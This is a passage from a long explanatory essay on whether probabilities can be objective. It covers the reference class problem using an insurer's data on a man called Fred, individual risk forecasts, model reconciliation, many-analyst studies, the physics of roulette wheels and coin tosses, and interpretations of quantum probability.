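| All the men | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Smokers | 2,000 | 1,300 | 65% |
| Runners | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Smokers who run | 8 | 6 | 75% |

All four percentages are correct, and Fred fits all four descriptions. The insurer has to choose which percentage to use as Fred's probability, a choice known as the *reference class problem*, and counting does not determine the answer.

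### The narrowest group with enough data

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using "the narrowest reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled". *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates this rule with a patient called Eric. If a doctor knows only that Eric has jaundice, the probability that he has hepatitis should be the frequency of hepatitis among people with jaundice. If the doctor learns that Eric also has a fever, and has good records of jaundiced patients with fevers, the doctor should use the frequency in that narrower group instead. This seems sensible, because the narrower group reflects more of what the doctor knows.

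For Fred, the narrowest group is the smokers who run. Six of the eight men in that group survived, so the rule gives 75% if eight men are enough. Eight is probably too few, because by the usual 95% standard, that result is compatible with any long-run survival rate from about 35% to 97%. But without that group, the rule doesn't give a single answer. The insurer has plenty of data on both smokers and runners, and neither group contains the other, so the answer could be 65% or 92%.

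More data would help only up to a point. Records of a million men might include 800 smokers who run, but Fred also has a job, a diet and a family history. Each further fact we match on shrinks the group, and eventually it contains only Fred, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

Doctors face the same difficulty when they use formulas to predict a patient's risk. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that valid formulas can give the same patient very different risks if they use different risk factors. It argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the people in a population. In the insurer's records, a formula that uses smoking gives Fred 65% and one that uses running gives him 92%, yet both can be accurate for the groups they distinguish.

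### A problem for every account of probability

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argued that versions of the problem, which philosophers usually treat as an objection to frequentism, also arise for other interpretations of probability. Someone who counts equally possible cases must choose how to divide the possibilities, as in the cube factory example. A logical probability depends on which evidence is included and which language is used to describe it. A propensity belongs to a kind of set-up, and Fred's next ten years fit many kinds. People who think credences should match known frequencies still have to choose which frequencies to use.

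A strict subjectivist avoids the reference class problem, because coherence allows the insurer to give Fred any probability. Hájek called such positions "no-theory theories". They avoid the problem by explaining too little about why anyone should use probabilities to guide their actions.

Hájek thought that part of the problem disappears if we treat conditional probability as basic. Fred then has one probability of surviving given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and we need not ask which is *the* probability. But Hájek conceded that the insurer still has to decide which one to act on. Someone with a full set of priors could condition on everything they know about Fred, but those priors would have to include an assumption about how survival depends on smoking and running together, and eight men provide little evidence about that.

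Calling a probability a credence does not settle which reference class to use. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities for individual patients as credences. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should determine the credence.

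### Kyburg's intervals

In *Objective Probability*, Henry Kyburg (2013) tried to base every probability on statistical knowledge. In his view, every event is unique, since nobody can repeat a particular coin toss, but every event also belongs to kinds. He therefore rejected the idea that repeatable events have statistical probabilities while unique events have only subjective ones. For example, someone wondering whether a friend will be at home tonight may know roughly, from years of experience, how often the friend goes to the cinema on weekdays. Kyburg considered such probabilities objective in the sense that the evidence fixes them.

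In the simplest version of his method, one lists the groups to which a person belongs. When two groups have different frequencies, the narrower one takes priority if it lies inside the other, and if neither lies inside the other, one discards both. If an insurer has no figures for smokers who run, this rules out smokers and runners, and it also rules out the group of all the men because those two groups are narrower. No group is left, so the method gives Fred no probability.

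To remedy this, Kyburg used intervals, which conflict only if neither lies inside the other. The insurer's records, again by the 95% standard, give 79% to 81% for all the men, 63% to 67% for smokers, 90% to 94% for runners and 35% to 97% for smokers who run. The intervals for smokers and runners conflict. The interval for smokers who run contains all the others, so it conflicts with none of them, and Fred's probability of surviving is between 35% and 97%.

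This answer avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has, but it helps little in setting a premium. Without any records of smokers who run, the interval would be 0% to 100%. A group containing only Fred has that interval too and passes the same test, so the method also needs a reason to prefer more precise intervals. Kyburg acknowledged that his definition was limited and referred to a fuller one he had published in 1983. Someone must also choose the 95% standard, and a stricter one would widen the intervals. Kyburg's method leaves less to judgement than Reichenbach's, but it often doesn't produce a definite number.

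### Individual risk

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the British statistician Philip Dawid examined what it could mean to say that one person has a certain risk. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traced the figure to the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of *up to* 87% by age 70 for people with mutations in either of two genes. The figure described a group, and Dawid asked whether she or her doctors were right to treat it as her own.

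Even very good data may support more than one probability for the same event. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams and 40% of students fail statistics. Both frequencies are relevant, but Karl's own failure rate doesn't reflect how hard the statistics exam is, and the failure rate for statistics doesn't reflect how able he is. A good forecast would combine both rates with everyone else's results in every subject, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how to do so.

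Dawid sees no clear reason to expect that adding more facts about a person would make the frequency settle at some value, which would be the person's true risk, and he sees little evidence for it. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the group shrinks with every added fact. With enough detail, even the probability of heads on a coin toss might become 0 or 1.

Dawid then started with a forecast for each individual, made by any method, and asked how well the forecasts fit the frequencies in groups, instead of deriving individual risks from groups. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average, but fails a check that looks only at odd-numbered days. Dawid's strictest check covers every group that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information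 and both pass all such checks, their forecasts must become almost identical in the long run.

This result is surprising because group frequencies almost determine numbers that nobody can measure individually. But it holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of cases and still pass. The result therefore does not determine a number for Fred. Also, no method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass whatever the weather does.

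The right forecasts also depend on the forecaster's information. Suppose one forecaster knows only when it has rained, and another also knows past temperatures and wind speeds. On days when the first says 40%, the second might say 10% or 80%. But if both pass their checks, the second forecaster's forecasts for those days will average 40%. Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be right for someone with limited information even if the weather is determined.

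Dawid concluded that objective individual risks do not exist, but he thought that a forecaster whose numbers had passed enough tests could claim to be reasonably "objective". As with Sumpter's football fan, we can rank forecasts without supposing that they approach a true value. Forecasters who use only a few characteristics can more easily match the frequencies, but their forecasts give less information about any particular person.

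### Reconciling two models

Dawid's convergence result requires an endless series of cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) builds on his work with a procedure that works with limited data. The procedure takes two *models*, meaning rules that give every person a probability, and uses their disagreements to improve them.

Suppose one model predicts survival from smoking alone and another from running alone.

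| Group | Men | Smoking model | Running model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who don't run | 1,992 | 65% | 79% | 14 |
| Smokers who run | 8 | 65% | 92% | 27 |
| Non-smokers who run | 992 | 84% | 92% | 8 |
| Non-smokers who don't run | 7,008 | 84% | 79% | 5 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the disagreement.** The insurer chooses a threshold, ε, for a gap that matters, here 10 percentage points. The models differ by more than this only for smokers, who make up 20% of the men. If each model were higher for some people, the procedure would treat those two sets of people separately. Here the running model is higher for every smoker.
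2. **Test the models there.** The insurer needs fresh records that played no part in building either model. Suppose these again show that 65% of smokers survive. The smoking model predicts 65% for them and the running model predicts 79% on average, so the running model fails.
3. **Correct the model that failed.** The insurer subtracts 14 points from the running model's prediction for every smoker.
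4. **Repeat.** The procedure stops when the models differ by more than ε for less than a chosen share of people, α, here 1%.

One correction is enough in this case. The models' estimates now differ by more than 10 points only for the eight smokers who run, for whom one model gives 65% and the other 78%.

Each correction lowers a model's *Brier score*, the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes. The reduction equals the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, which here is 0.2 × 0.14², or about 0.004.

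Roth and his co-authors used this to limit the number of rounds. If the models disagree by more than ε about at least a share α of people, then one of them must be the higher one for at least half of those people. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by at least ε, so at least one average must be ε/2 or more away from the actual frequency. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least α/2 × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. The procedure rounds its corrections, which can cost up to half of the gain. Since a Brier score can't go below 0, the number of rounds T satisfies

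T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the models' Brier scores at the start. For the insurer's two models, the limit is about 50,000 rounds, although one was enough. The amount of fresh data required grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), however complicated the models are.

Two people who accept the same data therefore can't keep disagreeing about large numbers of cases unless they refuse to correct their models. In practice, equally accurate models do sometimes disagree widely, but Roth and colleagues explain that this happens because researchers usually use only one type of model, such as decision trees of a certain size. A corrected model can be of a different type from the original.

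Agreement doesn't show that the models are true. Roth and his co-authors compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No one could use weather records to distinguish these worlds. Models can also agree because they leave out the same factor. If both insurers had ignored running, they would have agreed from the start and missed the difference between runners and everyone else.

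Fred is one of the eight men for whom the models' predictions still disagree. Roth and his co-authors discuss a similar person, Kasey, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise only that such people are rare enough for an institution to have experts look at each case, or to give each person the benefit of the doubt. An insurer that gave Fred the benefit of the doubt would use 78%.

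Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, later ran the procedure 4,517 times on real data on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. They used pairs of models that were about equally accurate but whose predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points for at least 5% of people. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256, and in nearly all cases the disagreement fell to zero.

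They also merged whole sets of models by reconciling them one after another, and found that the order affected the result. On one dataset, one order gave a final average squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. Two teams could therefore start with the same models, follow the procedure correctly and end up with different predictions. Simple averaging predicted better than reconciliation on the one task with a continuous quantity, although reconciliation did better when some of the models were very bad.

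Even models that nearly agree can lead to different decisions. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is above 50%, a patient would be treated if the model predicts 51% but not if it predicts 49%. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) addresses this by reconciling the decisions as well as the probabilities. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) extends reconciliation to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people.

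### What a p-value assumes

Medical researchers usually report one analysis rather than reconciling several, and the results depend on a statistical model. In the dexamethasone trial that Spiegelhalter discusses in Scientific American, the 95% interval for the reduction in ventilated patients' daily risk of death was 19% to 49%.

The trial's figure of 0.0001 is a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one, according to a model in which the treatment has no effect. It is not the probability that the treatment has no effect. According to Dawid, the statistician Ronald Fisher took a very small p-value to mean that either the treatment has an effect or something very improbable has happened. A third possibility is that some other part of the model is wrong.

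One of the trial's two false assumptions was that everyone in a group had the same probability of surviving. This assumption is a choice of reference class, because it ignores every difference between ventilated patients except which treatment they received.

In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers change such assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. For example, if patients' outcomes are not independent, the estimated effect may be less certain than the model implies. The calculation below shows how the trial's p-value, and a more marginal one, would change if the true variance of the estimate were two or four times as large.

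| Real variance compared with the model's | Strong result | Marginal result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Twice as large | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Four times as large | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Researchers conventionally call a result *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 0.05. Doubling the variance raises the marginal result's p-value well above this threshold but leaves the strong result's p-value far below it. The distortion in the trial was probably smaller, because the researchers randomised individual patients, which tends to spread shared risks over both groups. Spiegelhalter recommends extensive sensitivity analysis when results are marginal.

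### Many teams, one set of data

Researchers can measure how much analysts' choices matter by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

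In a larger ecology study by Elliot Gould and colleagues, 174 teams analyzed two datasets. One question was whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. Most teams found that they do, but the estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few were significant in the opposite direction. The other question was whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, and about a third of the estimates were significant in one direction or the other.

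The largest recent project, led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, covered 100 studies from the social and behavioural sciences, with at least five analysts reanalysing one claim from each. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, according to a Max Planck Institute notice, *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, where "the same" meant within 0.05 in Cohen's d. This is a narrow range, since researchers conventionally call a Cohen's d of 0.2 a small effect. A reanalysis could fall outside it and still support the original conclusion.

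These differences cannot come mainly from luck in collecting the data, since the analysts of each question all had the same data. That leaves judgement, mistakes and differences in how analysts understood the question. Analysts can easily understand a question differently. In the records of Fred's insurer, runners survive more often than non-runners by 13 percentage points overall, but by about 10 points among non-smokers. An analyst who compares all runners with all non-runners will report a different effect of running from one who compares only people with the same smoking habits, and neither has made a mistake. In the red card study, teams that used different control variables were likewise answering somewhat different questions.

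Nobody has worked out in general how much of the spread comes from each source. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues in which the choices that researchers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation between results, while 95.2% remained unexplained. The unexplained part may include many small judgements as well as mistakes. Gould and colleagues had other scientists rate the quality of each analysis, but the ratings weren't strongly related to how far an estimate was from the average. Methods that reviewers considered poor therefore don't account for much of the spread. The published ranges overstate reasonable disagreement if they include mistakes, but could understate it if analysts with similar training overlook the same options.

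Some researchers now use AI agents as the analysts, partly because human studies take a lot of work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers specified in advance the exact quantity the agents had to estimate, so the agents were less likely to answer different questions. They varied the underlying AI model and the wording of the instructions. A pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same financial market data. For one hypothesis, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7% a year. Agents can repeat an analysis under controlled conditions, but their disagreements may differ from those of human experts.

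Counting how many teams found an effect is a poor way to combine their results. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) explains that estimates from the same dataset are not independent. Twenty significant results from the same football records are much weaker evidence than twenty from separate sets of records.

A single researcher can do something similar by running every reasonable version of an analysis, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. This is one way to investigate stability, as Gelman and Hennig recommend. A wide range of results shows that a conclusion is fragile, but not which choices make it so. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) presents a method for finding those choices.

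Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Ten independent yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 analyses, and adding an unreasonable third option to one choice would add 512 more. When a drug's effect is as strong as dexamethasone's was in ventilated patients, almost any sensible list of analyses supports the same treatment decision. For Fred, the results range from 65% to 92%, and his premium depends on which one the insurer chooses.

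## When physics makes the number depend little on opinion

Fred's insurer could defend several figures, but nearly everyone agrees that a roulette wheel without a zero has a 1/2 probability of stopping on red. They agree even if they think the wheel is deterministic and the speed of each spin fixes the colour. The equal size of the sections doesn't fully explain this agreement, because a croupier's habits could favour some sections over others.

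In 1899 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how we can know that two cases are equally probable. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), he found a way to make some probabilities objective, now called the *method of arbitrary functions*. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) recounts that the philosopher Johannes von Kries had already suggested the idea, but without a precise proof.

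### Why Anna and Ben agree about red

A croupier spins a wheel with 36 equal sections, alternately red and black, past a fixed pointer. The possible starting speeds fall into narrow bands that alternately give red and black. If friction slows the wheel at a steady rate, the distance it turns is proportional to the square of its starting speed. For a spin of ten turns, starting about 0.14% faster takes the wheel one section further and changes the colour.

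Anna and Ben disagree about how far the croupier's spins go. Anna thinks every distance from 5 to 15 turns is equally probable. Ben thinks longer spins are more probable, and his probability curve rises in a straight line from zero at 5 turns to a peak at 15. Anna therefore gives a spin of more than ten turns a probability of 50%, while Ben gives it 75%. But their probabilities for red are almost the same, at 50% for Anna and 49.86% for Ben.

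To see why, pair each red band with the black band that follows it, and let *w* be the width of a band. Every point in the red band has a partner in the black band at a distance *w*. If the slope of the probability curve is never steeper than *M*, the curve's heights at the two points differ by at most *Mw*. The probabilities of the two bands therefore differ by at most *Mw* × *w*, or *Mw*². If the possible distances cover a range *L* made up of complete pairs, there are *L*/(2*w*) pairs, so the total probabilities of red and black differ by at most *MLw*/2. Since the two add up to 1,

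|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ *MLw*/4.

Ben's curve has a slope of 0.02 over a range of 10 turns, and each band is 1/36 of a turn wide, so his probability for red can differ from 1/2 by at most 0.0014. It differs by this full amount because his curve rises steadily across every pair of bands.

Poincaré proved that for any limit on the slope, the probability of red approaches 1/2 as the number of sections grows. *Less is Different* (2011) explains how Eberhard Hopf later obtained the same result for a wheel with a fixed number of sections by letting it spin faster and faster. At twice the speed, each band of speeds is half as wide.

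The method avoids much of the trouble with the cube factory, where spreading probability evenly over length, area or volume gave three different answers. For the wheel, spreading it evenly over speed or over distance gives almost the same probability of red.

### Beliefs that give a different answer

Some probability curves give a different answer. If Anna's curve rises and falls like a wave, with a peak in every red band and a trough of zero in every black one, her probability for red is about 82%. At its steepest points, such a curve is more than 500 times as steep as Ben's. As *Less is Different* points out, however many sections a wheel has, some curve makes red almost certain. Finding a magnet under the wheel would give Anna a good reason for such a curve.

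A gambler can also have better information about a particular spin. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) describes an experimenter with a private wheel who measured the ball's speed relative to the wheel and correctly predicted which half of the wheel the ball would fall into. Knowing the half would help a gambler bet on particular numbers, but it would hardly change the probability of red, because each half has about as many red sections as black. To predict the colour, the experimenter would need to know the stopping point to within about one section.

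The argument also fails if the bands are too wide. If the wheel had only two bands and spun less than one turn, even an unskilled croupier could choose the colour.

### The physics of a coin toss

Coins have wider bands than roulette wheels. If a coin makes ten full turns before someone catches it, spinning it 5% faster adds half a turn and reverses the result.

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an ideal coin with no thickness that spins end over end, meets no air resistance and doesn't bounce. The result depends on how fast the coin spins and how long it stays in the air, which depends on its upward speed. On a graph of spin against upward speed, heads and tails form alternating curved strips that get thinner at higher speeds. Keller proved that this coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speeds (Physics Today, 2011).

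Real coins also wobble. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a model that includes this. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains it by picturing an arrow at right angles to the coin's face. Suppose the arrow points straight up before the toss. While the coin is in the air, the direction of its angular momentum stays fixed, and the arrow circles around that direction. In a perfect toss, the angular momentum is horizontal and the arrow points upwards half the time. If the angular momentum is tilted from the horizontal by an angle δ of up to 45°, the arrow spends more of its time pointing upwards. From the geometry, the fraction is

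1/2 + arcsin(tan²δ)/π.

| Tilt | Time with the starting side up |
|---|---|
| 0° | 50% |
| 10° | 51% |
| 20° | 54% |
| 30° | 61% |
| 45° | 100% |

At a tilt of more than 45°, the coin wobbles without ever turning over. If the coin goes round many times and the moment of the catch is uncertain, the chance that it lands with its starting side up is roughly the share of the flight that side spends facing up. The exact speed then matters little, as with roulette, but the tilt matters however fast the coin spins. Diaconis and his colleagues measured the wobble of some real tosses and predicted that coins would land as they started about 51% of the time.

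### What 350,757 tosses showed

A bias of one percentage point is hard to detect because luck alone typically moves the percentage by about 1.6 points in 1,000 tosses. Most of the famous coin-tossing experiments also didn't record which side started facing up.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger test in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, caught them by hand and recorded which side started up. The coins landed on that side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They landed heads 50.0% of the time.

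The same-side rate varied between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%. Some of this variation was luck. The lowest rate, for example, came from only 1,600 tosses and is compatible with no bias. Allowing for luck, the researchers estimated that people's real rates had a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. They found practically no variation between coins in how often they landed heads. Differences between people therefore mattered more in these tosses than differences between coins, although Poisson had stressed the imperfections of real coins.

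The bias also seemed to shrink with practice. The average same-side rate began at about 51.5%, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that around 10,000 tosses might bring it close to 50%. People may learn to toss with less wobble, but the experiment couldn't rule out other causes, such as tiredness.

The people tossing the coins knew what the experiment was testing, so some might have influenced the results. The researchers filmed the sessions and found nothing suspicious, but they acknowledge that a future study should hide its purpose. The result doesn't depend on a few unusual people, since leaving out the four with the highest same-side rates lowers the average only to 50.6%. In an informal replication, 820 people made ten tosses each and got a same-side rate of 50.9%, although 8,200 tosses are too few to rule out 50%.

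These results make it harder to speak of "the" probability of heads.

| What someone knows before the toss | Reasonable probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Nothing about which side starts up | 50% |
| Heads starts up | About 51% |
| Heads starts up, and the tosser has had a same-side rate of 60% over 2,800 tosses | Perhaps somewhat below 60%, allowing for luck and practice |
| The exact starting conditions and the moment of the catch | Close to 0% or 100% |

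The 50% in the first row is an average over the two possible starting sides (half of 50.8% plus half of 49.2%), so it depends on how likely each starting side is as well as on the coin's motion. Someone who believes in chances can say that the rows describe different set-ups, each with its own chance, but then has to decide which details belong to the set-up. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that a person who always knew the starting side could expect to win about $19 by betting a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses, and they recommend hiding the starting side when the stakes are high.

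### Myrvold's hybrid probabilities

In *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Myrvold (2021) calls probabilities like the 1/2 for red *epistemic chances* and argues that they are neither ordinary credences nor chances. They depend partly on the limits of a person's knowledge of the starting conditions and partly on how the physical system develops from those conditions.

One of his examples is a ball that moves between 0 and 1 in steps, going from position *x* to 4*x*(1 − *x*) each time. If we know nothing about where it started, we might spread our probability evenly over all positions. The steps tend to send the ball towards the ends, so this even spread soon becomes close to a U-shaped curve. Almost any other smooth starting curve soon becomes close to the same one. The ball then has about a 41% chance of being within a tenth of either end, and only a 13% chance of being in the middle fifth. An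 even spread would give 20% for each.

Robertson and Franklin (2024) explain the example in their review, *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*. After five steps, a variety of starting curves come close to the U-shape. Even if the only uncertainty comes from a one-nanometre shake of the hand placing the ball, after 32 steps the ball is already more likely to be near the ends. Myrvold proved a limit on how long the process takes, provided that nobody believes the ball is especially likely or unlikely to start in particular very tiny regions.

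Robertson and Franklin regard the resulting probabilities as objective in two related ways: people come to agree on them, and they barely change if we start from different credences. But they prefer to call them "objectified credences", because the calculation starts from credences. That name seems better, since Ben's 49.86% is still his degree of belief about red. Unusually, its value comes almost entirely from facts about the wheel, so he could change his mind about the croupier without changing it much. Myrvold's account therefore explains how a credence can depend very little on opinion, without requiring anything halfway between a state of mind and a fact about the world.

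### Strevens's attempt to leave belief out

Michael Strevens wants probabilities for deterministic systems to be physical facts. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, he starts from a property he calls *microconstancy*. A wheel is microconstant if, within any small but not too small range of starting speeds, the same proportion of speeds leads to red. This proportion, the *strike ratio*, is 1/2 for our wheel and would be 1/3 if only a third of the sections were red.

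How often red comes up depends on the wheel's starting speeds as well as the strike ratio. If every speed that croupiers produced fell in a red band, the wheel would always stop on red. Strevens therefore adds facts about how often different starting speeds actually occur. If these frequencies vary smoothly with speed, the microconstant wheel stops on red about half the time, whatever anyone believes.

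Since Strevens relies on actual frequencies, he has to avoid the usual objections to frequentism. He imagines a universe in which people draw balls 10,000 times from an urn that is half red and half white, and by a fluke 90% of the draws are red. A simple frequentist must say that the probability of red is 90%. But another 500 draws would probably have been about half red, and Strevens thinks we should be able to infer this from a real physical probability. A frequency of 1/2 on the wheel meets this requirement, because the wheel's mechanism explains why further spins would give about the same frequency.

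He says something would "likely" have happened if it happens in nearly all of the closest alternative possibilities. He admits "nearly all" is vague and depends somewhat on context. He also needs a way to measure the share of possibilities without using physical probability, since that is what he is trying to explain. Myrvold doubts that such projects can succeed and compares them to getting "soup from a stone".

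### Whether smoothness needs a judgement

In *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2022), Chloé de Canson argues that neither account gets objectivity from the physics, because the method calculates one probability distribution from another. The resulting probabilities are of the same kind as the initial ones, so frequencies of starting speeds yield frequencies, and someone's credences yield credences.

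She also argues that physical motion is only one example of a more general effect. Suppose people have very different estimates of how many grains of sand are in a lorry. If each spreads their probability smoothly over millions of possible numbers, they will all give a probability of almost exactly 1/2 to the number being even, without anything having to move or develop.

This is a good objection to the claim that physics creates objectivity, but it doesn't undermine the weaker claim that physics can make disagreements irrelevant to a particular question. Roulette wheels do this reliably, and engineers can strengthen the effect by adding sections.

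But deciding what counts as "smooth" still takes judgement. Someone could invent a scale of speed that stretches the red bands and squeezes the black ones until red takes up 90% of it. A belief spread evenly over that scale would give red a probability of 90%. On the usual scale of metres per second, the same belief would look like a row of steep peaks. To reject that belief, we have to say that ordinary speed is a more sensible scale than the invented one, or that we have no evidence that croupiers can aim at red. Both are judgements, though easy ones to defend. Finer judgements matter little, because the bound keeps the probability of red within about 1.4 percentage points of 1/2 even for a curve ten times as steep as Ben's limit.

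### Probability in a box of gas

Physicists use similar reasoning on a much larger scale in *statistical mechanics*, which explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the motion of molecules. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, describes a gas confined to the left half of a box by a barrier. When someone removes the barrier, the gas spreads through the whole box and doesn't gather on the left again. The laws of molecular motion allow it to return, so physicists can say only that this is extremely improbable. If each of 100 molecules had an independent probability of 1/2 of being on the left, the probability that all of them were there would be less than one in 10³⁰.

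If classical mechanics is correct, the molecules' starting positions and speeds determine everything they will do, so it isn't obvious what this probability measures. The physicist Jean Bricmont thinks it expresses reasonable judgement under incomplete information. In *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019), he says that there are no true probabilities "out there", but that rules such as maximum entropy prevent the choice of probabilities from being arbitrary.

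Myrvold argues from how the molecules move instead of assuming that ignorance makes every starting position equally likely. After the molecules have moved for a while, many different credences about their starting positions lead to nearly the same predictions for pressure, temperature and other large-scale quantities. Physicists can then use the standard *equilibrium distribution* in place of anyone's detailed credences.

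This works for predictions, but not for conclusions about the past. Applied backwards, the equilibrium distribution would make it very probable that the gas was already spread out a minute ago, even if we remember removing the barrier. Myrvold says we shouldn't use it for the past, because we have records of the past and none of the future. The philosopher David Albert instead starts with an even distribution over the universe's possible detailed states, and avoids the false conclusions by also assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

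Robertson and Franklin object that Myrvold takes our better knowledge of the past for granted. They also think he explains why we should *expect* milk to mix with coffee, but not why it does mix. Someone who wants probabilities to explain events may therefore still want something like Strevens's physical probabilities.

### Quantum probabilities

Quantum mechanics is the best candidate for a theory whose probabilities don't depend on judgement. It describes a system by a *quantum state*, which gives each possible result of a measurement a number called an *amplitude*. Under the *Born rule*, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. For example, if a particle's amplitude for "spin up" is 4/5, the probability of measuring spin up is 16/25, or 0.64.

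The physicist Leslie Ballentine thinks such a probability is a physical fact about how someone prepared the particle, and supports this with an example in *Objective and Subjective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2007). A laboratory prepares a photon with vertical polarisation. Alice knows only that the polarisation is vertical or horizontal, while Bob knows only that it is vertical, horizontal or one of two diagonals. If each treats their possibilities as equally probable, the same quantum state summarises both their beliefs. A measurement then gives the result "vertical". Alice concludes that the laboratory prepared a vertical photon, but Bob gives this a probability of only 1/2, because a diagonal photon could also have given that result.

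Ballentine concludes that a quantum state can't represent what a person knows. The example shows that one photon's state leaves out some of Alice's and Bob's beliefs. But those beliefs concern how the laboratory prepares its photons, and because of them Alice and Bob would assign different quantum states to a pair of photons prepared in the same way. Someone who takes quantum states to be beliefs could therefore accept the example.

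Supporters of *QBism*, a view developed by Fuchs, Schack and others, do take quantum states to be beliefs. For a QBist, the 0.64 is one person's credence about what they will experience when they make the measurement. Even a probability of 1 means only that the person is completely confident, not that the result is guaranteed. In the more recent version of QBism, the Born rule works much like coherence. People can use it to check whether their credences about different measurements fit together, but it doesn't determine which credences to have.

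As Berghofer explains, a theorem by Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph doesn't refute QBism, because it is directed against the idea that a quantum state expresses incomplete knowledge of some underlying physical state, which QBists don't claim. QBism also doesn't imply that only one's own mind exists.

Berghofer's main worry is that QBism makes it hard to see how science could be objective, because its most fundamental theory would be only about personal beliefs. It is also hard to see how experiments could count against quantum mechanics if the theory only describes what someone is convinced of, since a failed prediction would show only that the person was mistaken. Berghofer tries to solve both problems by treating quantum probabilities as degrees of objective justification. The person's own experience goes into the quantum state, and the Born rule then gives the degree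 to which they are justified in expecting each result. On this view, quantum mechanics is like a source of advice with an excellent record, and we would have reason to stop trusting it if its firm predictions failed 90% of the time.

This gives experiments a clearer role, but Berghofer has to explain why a good record justifies one exact number. Believers in chance can simply say that 0.64 is the chance and that credence should match known chance. Their answer requires chances to exist, and the experiments don't settle whether they do.

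Measured frequencies agree very well with the Born rule, but several theories can account for them, and Ridley compares three. In *collapse theories*, a quantum state sometimes changes at random, so chance is a basic part of nature. In *Bohmian mechanics*, particles have definite positions and follow a deterministic law, so probability comes from not knowing exactly where they are, much as it does with a roulette wheel. In the *many-worlds* interpretation, every possible result occurs on some branch of reality. Its supporters have to explain what a probability of 0.64 means when both results are certain to happen, and why the number should follow the Born rule.

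The irregularity of quantum results can't show which of these theories is right, because deterministic rules can produce irregular results too. Bricmont gives the example of repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part. For almost every starting number, recording whether the number is below 1/2 at each step gives a sequence that looks just like a series of coin tosses. Ridley notes that there is no direct experimental evidence for collapse. Some collapse theories predict small departures from standard quantum mechanics, so better experiments may eventually confirm or exclude them. But no measured frequency could show whether QBism or Berghofer's view is right, because both use the Born rule and disagree only about what its probabilities mean.

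## How shared evidence brings opinions together, and when it fails

Few things besides a roulette wheel make people's starting opinions almost irrelevant, but shared evidence can have a similar effect. Anna and Ben started far apart on whether the die from the drawer was loaded, and five sixes in a row brought them close to agreement. They assumed that the die had a fixed chance of landing six and that they were learning what it was. De Finetti didn't believe in such chances, so he needed a different explanation of what they were doing.

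### Exchangeability

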